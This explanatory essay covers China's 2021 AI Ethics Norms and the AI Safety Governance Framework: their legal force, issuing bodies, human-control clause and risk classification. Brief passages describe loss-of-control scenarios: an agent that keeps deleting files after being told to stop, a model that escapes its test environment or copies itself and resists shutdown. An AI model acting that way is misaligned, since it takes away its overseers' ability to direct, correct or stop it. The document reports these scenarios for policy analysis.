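# China's 2021 AI Ethics Norms and its AI Safety Governance Framework

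## Who issues AI rules in China and what force they have

The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms) and the AI Safety Governance Framework are official Chinese documents on how people should develop, supply and use artificial intelligence (AI). A committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued the 2021 Norms on 25 September 2021. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published Framework 1.0 in September 2024 and has revised it each September since, as Framework 2.0 and 3.0. Both documents include the aim of keeping AI systems under human control. Neither is a law or carries penalties of its own.

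China has no comprehensive AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes rules spread across laws, regulations and mandatory standards for particular kinds of AI service. The authorities took a general AI law off the 2025 legislative agenda and chose to proceed through pilots, standards and narrow rules, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The force of a given text therefore depends a good deal on who issued it and under what title.

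### The ranks of Chinese instruments

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) sets out the upper levels of the country's legal hierarchy. The National People's Congress, which is the legislature, and its Standing Committee make laws, which rank below only the Constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and similar authorities make departmental rules, often titled "measures". Different ministries' rules have equal authority, each within its own field, and ministries can jointly issue a rule on a matter that falls to several of them. For example, the internet regulator and six other departments jointly issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023 (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*).

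Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, or add to their obligations, unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds. Only laws can set out crimes and their punishments. Article 91 lists ministries, commissions and comparable authorities as rule-makers, but not the expert committees that work under them. The head of the department must also sign an order to promulgate a departmental rule, whereas the 2021 Norms came out in the name of an expert committee.

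Standards get their force from a different statute, the Standardization Law. Under Article 2, companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones, in AppInChina's translation. A national standard's prefix shows which kind it is. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* lists GB (from *guobiao*, "national standard") for mandatory standards, GB/T for voluntary ones and GB/Z for guiding technical documents.

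| Instrument | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the Constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws |
| Departmental rule ("measures") | One or more ministries or similar authorities | Binding, but new duties need grounds in a higher text |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardization Administration | Companies must implement it |
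| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Voluntary; the state encourages adoption |
| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | Standardization Administration | Guidance |
| Committee text (norms, frameworks, technical documents) | An expert or standards committee | None of its own |

The Legislation Law does not rank standards, so the table places mandatory standards just below departmental rules only for convenience. English titles are a poor guide to legal force. "Measures" are binding, though the word sounds mild, and TC260 has published "basic requirements" that were formally only a technical document.

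### The issuing bodies

The fullest recent overview of the bodies involved is *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the bureaucracy's internal politics and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The bodies' formal positions are easier to establish than their influence.

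The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led China's early AI policy, and its expert committees wrote what Sheehan calls "soft law", official guidance that states expectations without penalties. One of these committees, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, issued the 2021 Norms. In 2023 the Communist Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and placed the commission's office in MOST, and the ministry turned towards research strategy and planning. Sheehan finds it less involved in domestic regulation since then. MOST had led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science, including AI, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took the lead when these became a final regulation in 2025.

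The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has been the main author and enforcer of binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The industry ministry co-signs these rules. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has an unpublicised role in coordinating AI policy between ministries. Two accounts agree that the CAC answers to the Party leadership and not simply to the cabinet, but they differ on which Party body oversees it. Sheehan describes it as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

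TC260 answers formally to the Standardization Administration and in practice to the CAC. The Standardization Administration formed it, according to a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, in China Daily, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). That administration also approves, numbers and discloses mandatory national standards, according to *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), a translation by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. In day-to-day policy, though, Sheehan puts TC260 under the CAC, and the history of the Framework supports his view. The national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, led the drafting of Framework 2.0 with the CAC's guidance, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). The CAC also guided Framework 3.0, and its own data and technology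 centre was among the drafters, according to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, sees the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. Although the Framework is at the bottom of the table above, it is quite close to the regulator that writes the binding rules.

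### Anquan, loss of control and catastrophic risk

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which engineers who work in English keep separate. Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, calls for separate Chinese terms in *此安全非彼安全*. Zhao defines safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security in terms of the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A driverless car that misreads a junction has a safety problem. If a hacker can take over its brakes, it has a security problem that soon becomes a safety problem too.

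*Anquan* can be correctly translated as either "safety" or "security". The title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "safety" in the document's name and "cybersecurity" in the committee's name just below. Xinhua's English report on the first version, published in China Daily, called it a "security governance framework".

The ambiguity matters beyond translation because *anquan* in Chinese policy also covers the political security of the state. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined a standard for generative AI that lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. China Media Project concludes that the phrase "AI safety" partly misleads Western readers who see agreement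 in such texts. Sheehan has argued that the Chinese term has begun to include international concerns. In his 2026 account, the CAC focused for years on "content security" but has widened its work over roughly two years to cover psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction). The two readings are compatible because the regulator has added new risks to its list without removing the old ones. An English sentence about "AI safety" in China may therefore refer to a chatbot's answers on Taiwan or to a model that breaks out of its test environment, and readers can tell which only from the context.

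"Loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) has a clearer meaning: people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be small, as when an agent keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop. It could also be very large, if a highly capable system spread across networks and resisted every attempt to shut it down. Chinese officials now discuss fairly concrete cases. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports her concern that such models could bypass the isolated environments in which developers test them and attack real systems.

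Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. AI might cause such harm through loss of control, though most imaginable losses of control would not be catastrophic. Deliberate misuse might also cause it, for instance if people use a model to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In that case the AI may do exactly what its users want, so a catastrophe need not involve loss of control. Writers also disagree about what counts as catastrophic risk. China Media Project would include an authoritarian government's use of AI to shape public opinion, which a Chinese regulator would be unlikely to list as a risk.

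### From the 2017 plan to Framework 3.0

The line of documents begins with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* dates to 8 July 2017. The State Council issued it, with the aim of making China a global leader in AI by 2030, and MOST was its lead implementer and probably its lead author, in Sheehan's judgement. It is above all a plan for growth. Ethics and governance came in through MOST's committees, which published the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and the Norms two years later. The Norms' opening lines present them as a way of carrying out both the plan and the principles, as the English translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) shows. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

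In October 2023 China put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement of how it wants the world to govern AI. Sheehan traces some of its language to the earlier principles from MOST's committees. The Framework was "formulated to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative", according to the official English text of its first version, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) reproduces. TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at China's annual cybersecurity week. Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 at the same event in Kunming (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). Framework 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026.

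Later documents in this line take vocabulary and policy direction from earlier ones, but not legal authority, since a development plan is not an administrative regulation and a diplomatic initiative places no duties on a Chinese company. The work also moved from the science ministry's ethicists and advisers to a standards committee that the cyberspace regulator can influence.

### How soft law reaches a company

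The sources agree that the Norms and the Framework are not formally binding. CSET's introduction to the 2021 Norms notes that they specify no enforcement method or punishment. Zhang, in *China*, a lawyer's overview of Framework 1.0, writes that the framework is not a law, regulation or national standard. The day after Framework 3.0 was released, a foreign ministry spokesman described it as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A court therefore could not act against a company solely for ignoring these texts.

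Ignoring a non-binding TC260 document might still be unwise, as an earlier one shows. The Interim Measures of 2023 are broad, and companies wanted to know what they had to do in practice. TC260 responded with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), and issued the final version in March 2024. The document had no GB number and so no binding force. Geopolitechs calls texts of this type interim "quasi-standards", yet CSET introduced its translation by writing of processes that Chinese AI companies "must adopt". Both descriptions make sense because the CAC requires AI models to be registered and tested against technical standards before release. A developer that wants to pass has good reason to follow the document the examiners are likely to rely on.

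In May 2024 TC260 released a draft recommended national standard that kept most of the technical document's content. The committee justified the draft by saying that regulators and companies already agreed on the text and that the industry had widely put it into practice. The draft dropped the requirement that providers building on another company's foundation model use only models registered with the authorities. Geopolitechs reports that this followed many complaints from industry and experts. Soft law in China can therefore be a trial run, and companies that take part have some chance of changing the result.

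According to China Briefing, authorities often use recommended (GB/T) standards as the technical benchmark when they judge whether a company has complied with binding statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A company may depart from the standard, but it then has to persuade the regulator that it met the statute in some other way. Even a GB/Z document may affect sales. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) describes GB/Z 177-2026, which grades consumer devices by intelligence. Leading firms are piloting it, the industry ministry plans a product catalogue based on the grades, and SESEC expects informal control over market access to follow.

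The Framework affects daily compliance less directly than any of these, because it is general and no one tests products against it. Its effect comes through the standards that TC260 writes next. When the first version appeared, SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* predicted that new Chinese standards would largely follow its elements and that lawmakers would consult it. By 2026, according to Sheehan, the risk classification in Framework 2.0 was serving as the roadmap for batches of technical standards, many of them from a new TC260 working group on AI. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard. This is good evidence that the Framework guides the standards programme, but weaker evidence that any single recommendation will reach a standard, since a clause can be dropped between drafts, as the one on registered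 foundation models was.

The 2021 Norms have much less institutional backing than the Framework. The CAC, not MOST, runs the registration and testing of models, and TC260 belongs to the CAC's side of the system. A company's lawyers in 2026 would read the Framework for hints of the next compulsory standard, but would have far less reason to read the Norms for them.

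## The 2021 ethics norms

The 2021 Norms have weak institutional backing, but on paper they reach more widely than any of China's binding AI rules. Their 25 short articles, in six chapters, cover ministries, laboratories, sellers and ordinary users of every kind of AI. The committee that wrote them was formed in February 2019 and issued much shorter, broader principles that June, according to Shen's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*. For the Norms, the committee did research, drafted the text and held a round of consultation. MOST's notice of 26 September 2021, which includes the full Chinese text, mentions public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

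### Purpose, scope and the six basic norms

Under Article 1, the norms are meant to build ethics into every stage of an AI system's life, promote fairness, justice, harmony and *anquan*, and avoid problems such as bias, discrimination and leaks of private information. The problems listed are all harms to particular people or groups, and they do not include large accidents.

Article 2 applies the Norms to individuals, companies and other institutions that take part in any of four activities. "Management" means strategic planning, resource allocation, supervision, and the making of policies, laws and technical standards. "Research and development" covers everything from scientific research to product development. "Supply" covers production, operation and sales, and "use" covers buying, consuming and operating AI products and services. The Norms therefore apply to a civil servant who drafts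 an AI standard, an engineer who has to meet it, and a teenager who uses a chatbot.

Some reference works misstate the status of the Norms. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, labels them "proposed" and not yet in force, but Article 25 put them into effect on the day of publication. Digital Policy Alert's *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Code adopted* gives the correct status. The AGORA entry also classes the Norms as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government, although the translation in the same entry includes five articles on management.

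Article 3 sets out six basic norms for all four activities. Under the human welfare norm, people should respect human rights and shared human values, follow national or regional ethics and put the public interest first. The fairness norm includes a practical demand that suppliers offer alternatives to vulnerable groups who need them. The privacy norm restates data protection principles such as consent, lawfulness and necessity. In *AI Ethics*, a review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kaushik (2021) wondered how the privacy norm would relate to the Personal Information Protection Law, which China had just passed.

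The other three norms deal with control, responsibility and ethical literacy. The committee holds that humans are always ultimately responsible, so a company cannot blame its algorithm. It also says that everyone involved should help set up accountability mechanisms and not evade investigations. Finally, it asks people to learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks. An official could use that wording to criticize a complacent company or to dismiss a warning as alarmist.

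### The human-control clause

Article 3(4) is the most directly relevant to loss of control. It sets out the general principle that humans should have full power to make their own decisions. It gives them the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. It also requires that AI always remain under human control.

These rights place very different demands on a company. A bank can honour the right to refuse by keeping a clerk at the counter, and a chatbot maker can honour the right to leave with a button that closes the conversation. The right to halt the system is harder to honour, because closing a chat window leaves the model running for everyone else. Either this right belongs to someone with more access than an ordinary user, or it adds little to the right to leave. The Chinese text gives the rights to *renlei* (人类),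 humans in general, whereas Article 16 refers to *yonghu* (用户), users. The committee did not say which human may stop which system. Kaushik expected the clause to be extremely burdensome for companies. It would be if any user could stop any system, but much less so if only the operator could.

Of the two English translations in circulation, CSET's gives humans a right to "terminate" the operation of AI systems, while the version in AGORA has "suspend". "Suspend" is the better translation, because the Chinese verb is 中止 (*zhongzhi*), which means to break something off partway. The copy that Sun Yat-sen University hosts has the same characters. Chinese lawyers distinguish this verb from 终止, which means to end something for good, and a court that suspends (中止) a case can take it up again later. The two verbs are pronounced the same, which may explain CSET's choice.

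CSET's slip makes little difference in an emergency, because either verb lets someone stop a misbehaving system immediately. It would matter afterwards if the operator wanted to switch the system back on, because a right to suspend a system doesn't include a right to keep it off or have the model deleted. But people may use a reversible stop sooner, because a false alarm does less harm.

CSET translates the final demand more accurately. The Chinese is 人类控制之下, "under human control", but AGORA's version says "under meaningful human control". AGORA took its version from the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences directs the centre, according to his Paris Peace Forum biography. He was also a member of the committee that issued the Norms. In *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, Zeng Yi (2022) wrote that AI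 should remain under meaningful human control. The addition of "meaningful" was therefore probably deliberate, and may reflect how at least one committee member understood the clause or wanted foreigners to understand it.

"Meaningful human control" became a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat it as more than the right to operate a system. An operator who has a stop button but cannot tell what the system is doing, or has two seconds to decide, has control in name only. The Chinese wording omits "meaningful", so a company could argue that the button was enough. If the word were included, the company would also have to give the operator information, time and training. Other articles cover some of this. Article 12 calls for systems that people can understand and control, and Article 22 calls for users to learn the skills needed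 in emergencies. The Norms as a whole therefore come fairly close to meaningful control without using the word "meaningful".

The control clause is in tension with Article 12, though. Article 3(4) calls for AI to be "always" (始终) under human control, while Article 12 calls for developers only to "gradually" (逐步) achieve AI that people can verify, audit, supervise, trace and predict. Until developers get there, people would have to control systems that they cannot fully audit or predict. Having the right to halt a system also doesn't guarantee the ability to do so. If a model had copied itself to servers that its operator did not know about, the operator would still have the right to halt it but could not exercise that right. The Norms include no test of whether a stop command works.

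### Eighteen norms for four activities

Articles 5 to 9 cover management, so they apply mainly to the state. Under Article 5, officials should practise "agile governance" by understanding the limits of AI as well as its potential, continually adjusting their methods and not chasing quick results. Under Article 6, they should follow the rules on AI themselves and respond to public concerns. Article 9 encourages varied technologies and international cooperation on governance frameworks and standards.

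Article 7 concerns abuse of power by the people who govern AI. They should define the duties and limits of their own power, set conditions and procedures for using it, and respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety. The article prohibits any improper use of power that harms the lawful rights of people or organisations. English readers can easily miss this focus on power because China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021) summarises the article as the correct exercise of "rights", but the Chinese word in the body of the article, 权力, means power.

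Article 7 is also the article furthest from Chinese practice. Kaushik pointed to facial recognition that tracks Uighurs and emotion-detection software used on them in Xinjiang, and was mystified that such a state would issue an ethics code at all. Article 7 makes no exception for the police, and it has no complaints procedure, so anyone wronged by an official has to seek a remedy under other laws.

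Articles 10 to 13 rely on developers' self-restraint. Under Article 10, developers are to review their own work and avoid research that violates ethics. AGORA translates this review as "self-censorship", which is a possible meaning of the Chinese phrase (自我审查) but an unlikely one here. Article 11 calls for data that are complete, timely, consistent and accurate, and Article 13 calls for ethics review during data collection and algorithm development to avoid bias. Article 12 lists technical properties, including transparency and resistance to interference. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) summarizes it as a rule that AI should be explainable, and warns that overly rigid explainability requirements may hinder the technology. Article 12 gives little cause for that concern, because it sets no level of explanation and does not say who should receive one.

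The norms on supply extend into competition policy. Article 14 forbids suppliers to infringe intellectual property or to use "data monopoly" or "platform monopoly" to disrupt orderly competition. A company may still be dominant, and may hold far more data than its rivals, as long as it does not use that position to damage competition. Beijing was then campaigning against its largest internet companies, and Shen linked the Norms to the aim of reining in Big Tech. The other supply norms are more like consumer protection. Suppliers must not sell products that fail quality standards (Article 15). They must tell users that a product contains AI, state what it can and cannot do, and give them a simple way to switch the AI on or off (Article 16). Article 17 covers emergencies.

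Articles 18 to 22 cover users, who may be a ministry that buys software or a person at home. They should assess a product before they use it, keep to its proper scope and respect the wishes of people who would rather do without AI. Article 20 forbids illegal uses and "strictly" forbids endangering national security, public safety or safety in production. Under Article 21, users should report security flaws, gaps in the law, and regulation that lags behind the technology, though a bank or a hospital is more likely to do so than a person at home.

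### Severe risk in Articles 8 and 17

Article 8 asks those who manage AI to study its potential risks, monitor and assess them systematically, set up an early-warning mechanism and get better at handling ethical risks. It opens with "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Party expression for preparing for the worst outcome first. The expression can cover catastrophes. *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a Central Party School paper by Weng Chunlu (2025), starts from bottom-line thinking and works out how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl" with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and redundant safeguards. But Weng was writing four years after the Norms, and Article 8 contains none of these measures, so an official could satisfy it by tracking complaints about biased hiring software.

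Article 17 is more practical. Suppliers should monitor their systems, act on user feedback, guard against systemic failures, and prepare emergency mechanisms and plans to compensate for losses. They should also be ready at all times to help the "relevant" parties intervene in a system in accordance with the law. This partly fills a gap in the right to halt, because someone with technical access has to be on call. The relevant parties presumably include regulators, in which case a supplier that refused to help them shut down a dangerous service would violate the Norms.

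The norms are weakest in their coverage of laboratories. The emergency duty applies to those who produce, operate or sell AI, and the chapter on research and development has no equivalent. If a laboratory lost control of a model during testing, before it had a product, only the control clause and Article 12's general call for controllability would apply. The officials who run the early-warning mechanism might never hear of the incident, because no article requires developers to report incidents to the government.

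The committee did not name any catastrophic scenario in the Norms. The text does not mention mass casualties, weapons, systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, or a level of capability at which a developer should stop. The 2019 principles called for research on potential future risks from "increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina's translation), but the Norms omit that wording. The timing partly explains these omissions, since ChatGPT came out 14 months after the Norms. General duties of monitoring and intervention can still cover dangers that the drafters did not foresee, but developers cannot test a product for those dangers until someone has described them.

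### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

Suppose that a city hospital buys a system that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. The use of AI in healthcare was already under discussion in 2021. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a MERICS study of Chinese AI ethics, examined it alongside autonomous driving and public security. Most of the duties that apply to the hospital's system are stated directly in the norms' articles.

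| Party | Activity under Article 2 | Main duties (article) |
|---|---|---|
| Health authority | Management | Keep its own power within set limits (7); monitor risks and run an early-warning mechanism (8) |
| Developer | Research and development | Check the quality of the training scans (11); make the system understandable and controllable (12); look for bias, such as worse results for older patients (13) |
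| Vendor | Supply | Meet quality standards (15); state what the system cannot detect (16); monitor it after the sale and keep an emergency plan (17) |
| Hospital and its radiologists | Use | Assess the system beforehand (18); keep to its proper scope (19); report faults (21); learn to operate it and to handle emergencies (22) |

The patient has mainly rights rather than duties. She may refuse to let the software read her scan, and Article 19 requires the hospital to respect her refusal. It is less clear whether anyone must tell her about the software, because Article 16 requires suppliers to inform "users", and the user here is arguably the radiologist. The hospital should tell her anyway, because she cannot make the choice Article 3(4) gives her without knowing about the software.

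Now suppose the hospital installs new scanners and the system starts to miss small tumours. A radiologist who notices this should tell the vendor promptly (Article 21). The vendor's monitoring should already have caught the fault, and the vendor now has to respond and help the hospital intervene (Article 17). On any reading of Article 3(4), the hospital may halt the system at once. Its doctors then read every scan themselves again, which works only if they have kept up the skill. If the health authority has set up its early-warning mechanism, it can alert other hospitals that use the same scanners.

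By then one patient's cancer may have grown for months. Article 3(5) rules out blaming the machine, but it does not divide responsibility between the developer, vendor, hospital and doctor. The patient cannot sue under the Norms, so she would have to rely on the ordinary law on medical harm and defective products. The Norms are probably most useful to the hospital before the purchase, as a checklist for the contract. If the hospital writes the monitoring duty, the stop procedure and the compensation plan into its contract with the vendor, those terms become binding.

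### Reception and the lack of penalties

The first press reports took the Norms seriously. MLex's *New AI standards published by China's Ministry of Science and Technology* (2021) described "sweeping ethical standards" already in effect. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told Shen that the Norms were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics, and that it had previously issued only high-level principles. She saw the state "opting for a heavy-handed model" and thinking about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks". The Norms' articles do not mention existential risk, so her second remark is about the thinking she saw behind the policy.

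A few months later, Sheehan described the ministry's method very differently in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022). He compared the CAC's rules for online algorithms, the testing and certification tools of a think tank under the industry ministry, and MOST's work on ethics. He called MOST's approach the lightest of the three because it left companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He wrote that it resembled the AI principles of UNESCO and the OECD and was out of step with the government's increasingly hands-on approach to technology. The two views do not strictly conflict, since Arcesati was discussing the state's ambitions and Sheehan one ministry's tools. Sheehan's view has held up better on the force of the Norms. In a later overview, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he lists them as high-level guidance.

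Kaushik's November 2021 review was the harshest, calling the text loosely drafted, apparently hurried, and full of lofty ideals that are easy to prescribe and very hard to put into practice. Some of this is unfair to the drafters, because Kaushik was evidently using a poor English translation. The review cites a demand to "rush for quick success", when Article 5 warns against that, and it objects to the phrase "inclusiveness and inclusiveness", which is two different words in Chinese. The complaint that the Norms are hard to put into practice still applies with a better translation. Chinese state media were much warmer. Beijing Review (2023) called the document "seminal" and presented China's work on AI ethics as a precedent for other nations.

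The most serious objection to the norms is that they lack penalties. Article 23 has the committee interpret the norms and guide their implementation, but gives it no power to inspect or punish. Three Chinese scholars, Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, find the same gap in most of the country's soft law on AI, and add that without supervision nobody can verify its effect. Their best evidence is that they found no ethics review case or transparency report from Megvii, Tencent or Alibaba, although all three companies had set up ethics committees. They also warn that companies can use unenforceable ethics principles to avoid regulation or delay legislation.

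Defenders of the Norms can point to Article 24, which invites government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms and measures. On this view, the committee wrote a template and left enforcement to other bodies. Zeng Xiong and colleagues are sympathetic to the general idea and describe soft law as a possible "ferryman" to hard law.

Some later events fit this account. Sheehan reports that MOST went on to encourage leading technology companies to set up ethics committees and audit their own products. Alibaba announced its committee in September 2022, and its six principles included trustworthy and controllable AI. Under China's 2026 measures on AI ethics reviews, reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, according to a summary on the Hunan provincial government's website. These match three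 of the six headings in Article 3.

The matching phrases suggest a link, but they are common in Chinese policy writing, and the reviewers' list may have come from elsewhere. Article 24 also only invites companies to write their own rules. A company that wrote none would not be violating it, and one that wrote some could leave out penalties, as the committee had.

The committee promised in Article 25 to revise the Norms as AI and society developed. MOST's website still carried the original wording in December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT and three months after TC260 published Framework 1.0.

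## The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024

The 2021 Norms do not describe any catastrophe, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes two. In one, people without expert training use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. In the other, an AI system copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The Framework lists 26 risks in total, and most are much more ordinary, such as biased training data and leaked business secrets.

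According to China Media Project (2024), a Communist Party decision in July 2024 showed that AI safety had moved rapidly up the agenda, and Politburo members and prominent scientists had acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity. TC260's technical document on generative AI, from earlier that year, had focused on domestic concerns such as political content, according to *2024 in Review*, an issue of the Beijing group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Gao Lin, the head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called the new framework one of the government's "landmark achievements", according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

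### Principles and structure

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework opens with a list of general aims. One is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the next is to treat the prevention of safety risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal". The committee does not say which aim should take priority if a safety test would delay a product.

The framework sets out four principles for the authorities. They should be "inclusive and prudent", leaving room for new AI products but acting promptly against threats to national security, the public interest or people's rights. They should be "agile" and adjust their measures as the risks change. They should combine technology with management, so that developers, providers and users are each responsible for their own part. Finally, they should cooperate across disciplines, regions and countries. These principles are so broad that they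 seem to rule out few policies, if any.

The rest of the framework is more practical. It classifies the risks, proposes 21 technical measures and ten governance measures, and gives separate guidelines to four audiences. A table at the end matches each risk with measures. For example, "unreliable output" includes hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact. The technical measures listed for it are making AI more explainable and following secure development standards, and the governance measures are research on explainability and a system of responsible development. Under the guidelines for providers, a company that offers the model to the public should also make sure users understand how accurate the product is.

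Geopolitechs calls Framework 1.0 both a "toolbox" and a "declaration". "Declaration" suits it better, because it describes most of the tools in only a sentence or two.

The governance measures are mostly tasks for the state, although TC260 writes "we should" throughout and names no ministry or deadline. They include labels on AI output, ethics review standards, emergency drills, a channel for public complaints and the training of safety specialists. The most ambitious measure, in section 5.1, calls for the registration of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", or that work in particular industries. These systems would need safety protection throughout their life, including research and testing. This goes further than the 2021 Norms, which hardly covered laboratory work, but the Framework does not give a figure for the threshold or specify what the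 protection should include.

The Framework contains 35 guidelines. The ten for developers include securing the training environment, testing models regularly, writing detailed test reports and being able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. They do not include holding back a model that fails a test. Some of the ten for service providers concern honesty towards customers, such as publishing a product's limitations. Providers should also monitor their systems in real time and promptly report safety incidents to the authorities, which the Norms did not require of anyone.

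"Users in key areas" are those in government departments, critical information infrastructure, and fields that directly affect public safety or health. The nine guidelines for these users include conducting regular audits and being able to return quickly to manual methods after an accident. The six guidelines for general users are mostly consumer advice, such as choosing reputable suppliers, reading the terms, not sharing sensitive information, and watching for addiction in children.

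### Twenty-six risks in seven groups

TC260 divides the risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come from its misuse, abuse or malicious use. Each class has 13 entries.

| Class | Group | Risks | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias; lack of robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attacks | Improve explainability; follow secure development standards |
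| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection and use; improper or poisoned content; poor annotation; leaks | Follow data rules; protect intellectual property; exclude sensitive weapons data; secure personal and important data; use truthful, diverse sources; obey rules on data transfers and exports |
| Inherent | Systems | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; disrupted supply chains | Disclose risks and label output; protect shared platforms; keep services running; check the supply chain and repair flaws |
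| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; confusion about what is AI-made; leaks by careless staff; cyberattacks; flaws passed on when developers reuse a model | Protect models from tampering; control the output of personal and important data |
| Application | Real-world | Failures in sectors such as finance, energy and transport; crime; misuse of dual-use technology, including for weapons | Limit services to their purpose; trace end use |
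| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare | Detect and regulate untruthful output; prevent abusive profiling; develop tests for AI-generated content |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; disruption of the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable | Filter data and check output for discrimination; install emergency controls in key sectors |

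In an adversarial attack, someone crafts an input that fools a model. An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its training data. An information cocoon forms when personalised feeds show people only the kind of content they already like. Cognitive warfare is the use of information to change what a population believes.

Geopolitechs, writing in 2025, credits Framework 1.0 with a third class, derivative risks, but TC260 added that class only in Framework 2.0.

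The two classes overlap a good deal. Bias is an inherent risk when it enters through training data and an ethical risk when someone uses AI to sort people into groups and treat them unfairly. Data leaks also appear in both classes. The division still gives a rough idea of who should act. A developer can fix a backdoor in a software library, but only the employer can stop its staff from pasting business secrets into a chatbot.

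The closing table is less reliable, and a company that relied on it alone would sometimes apply the wrong remedy. For failures of AI in transport, finance or medicine, the only technical measure TC260 lists is section 4.2.2(b), which is about tracing end use to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. This is probably a mistake, since that measure would not help the passenger of a self-driving car with faulty software. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the listed measure protects the model from tampering rather than protecting the victims of the attacks.

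### Two passages on extreme harm

Section 3.2.2(c) concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. TC260 warns that AI can threaten national, economic and public health security by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who seek nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The concern is how much AI adds to what a person can already do. A trained chemist may already know how to make a poison, while a beginner might succeed only with step-by-step help.

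The passage covers help with designing, synthesising, acquiring and using such weapons. This is sensibly broad, because a model that refused to discuss synthesis could still help someone to plan an attack. The list of weapons omits radiological ones, the R in CBRN, though it gives only examples. The passage also does not cover help to people who are already experts, or military AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) had called on all countries to be prudent about military AI.

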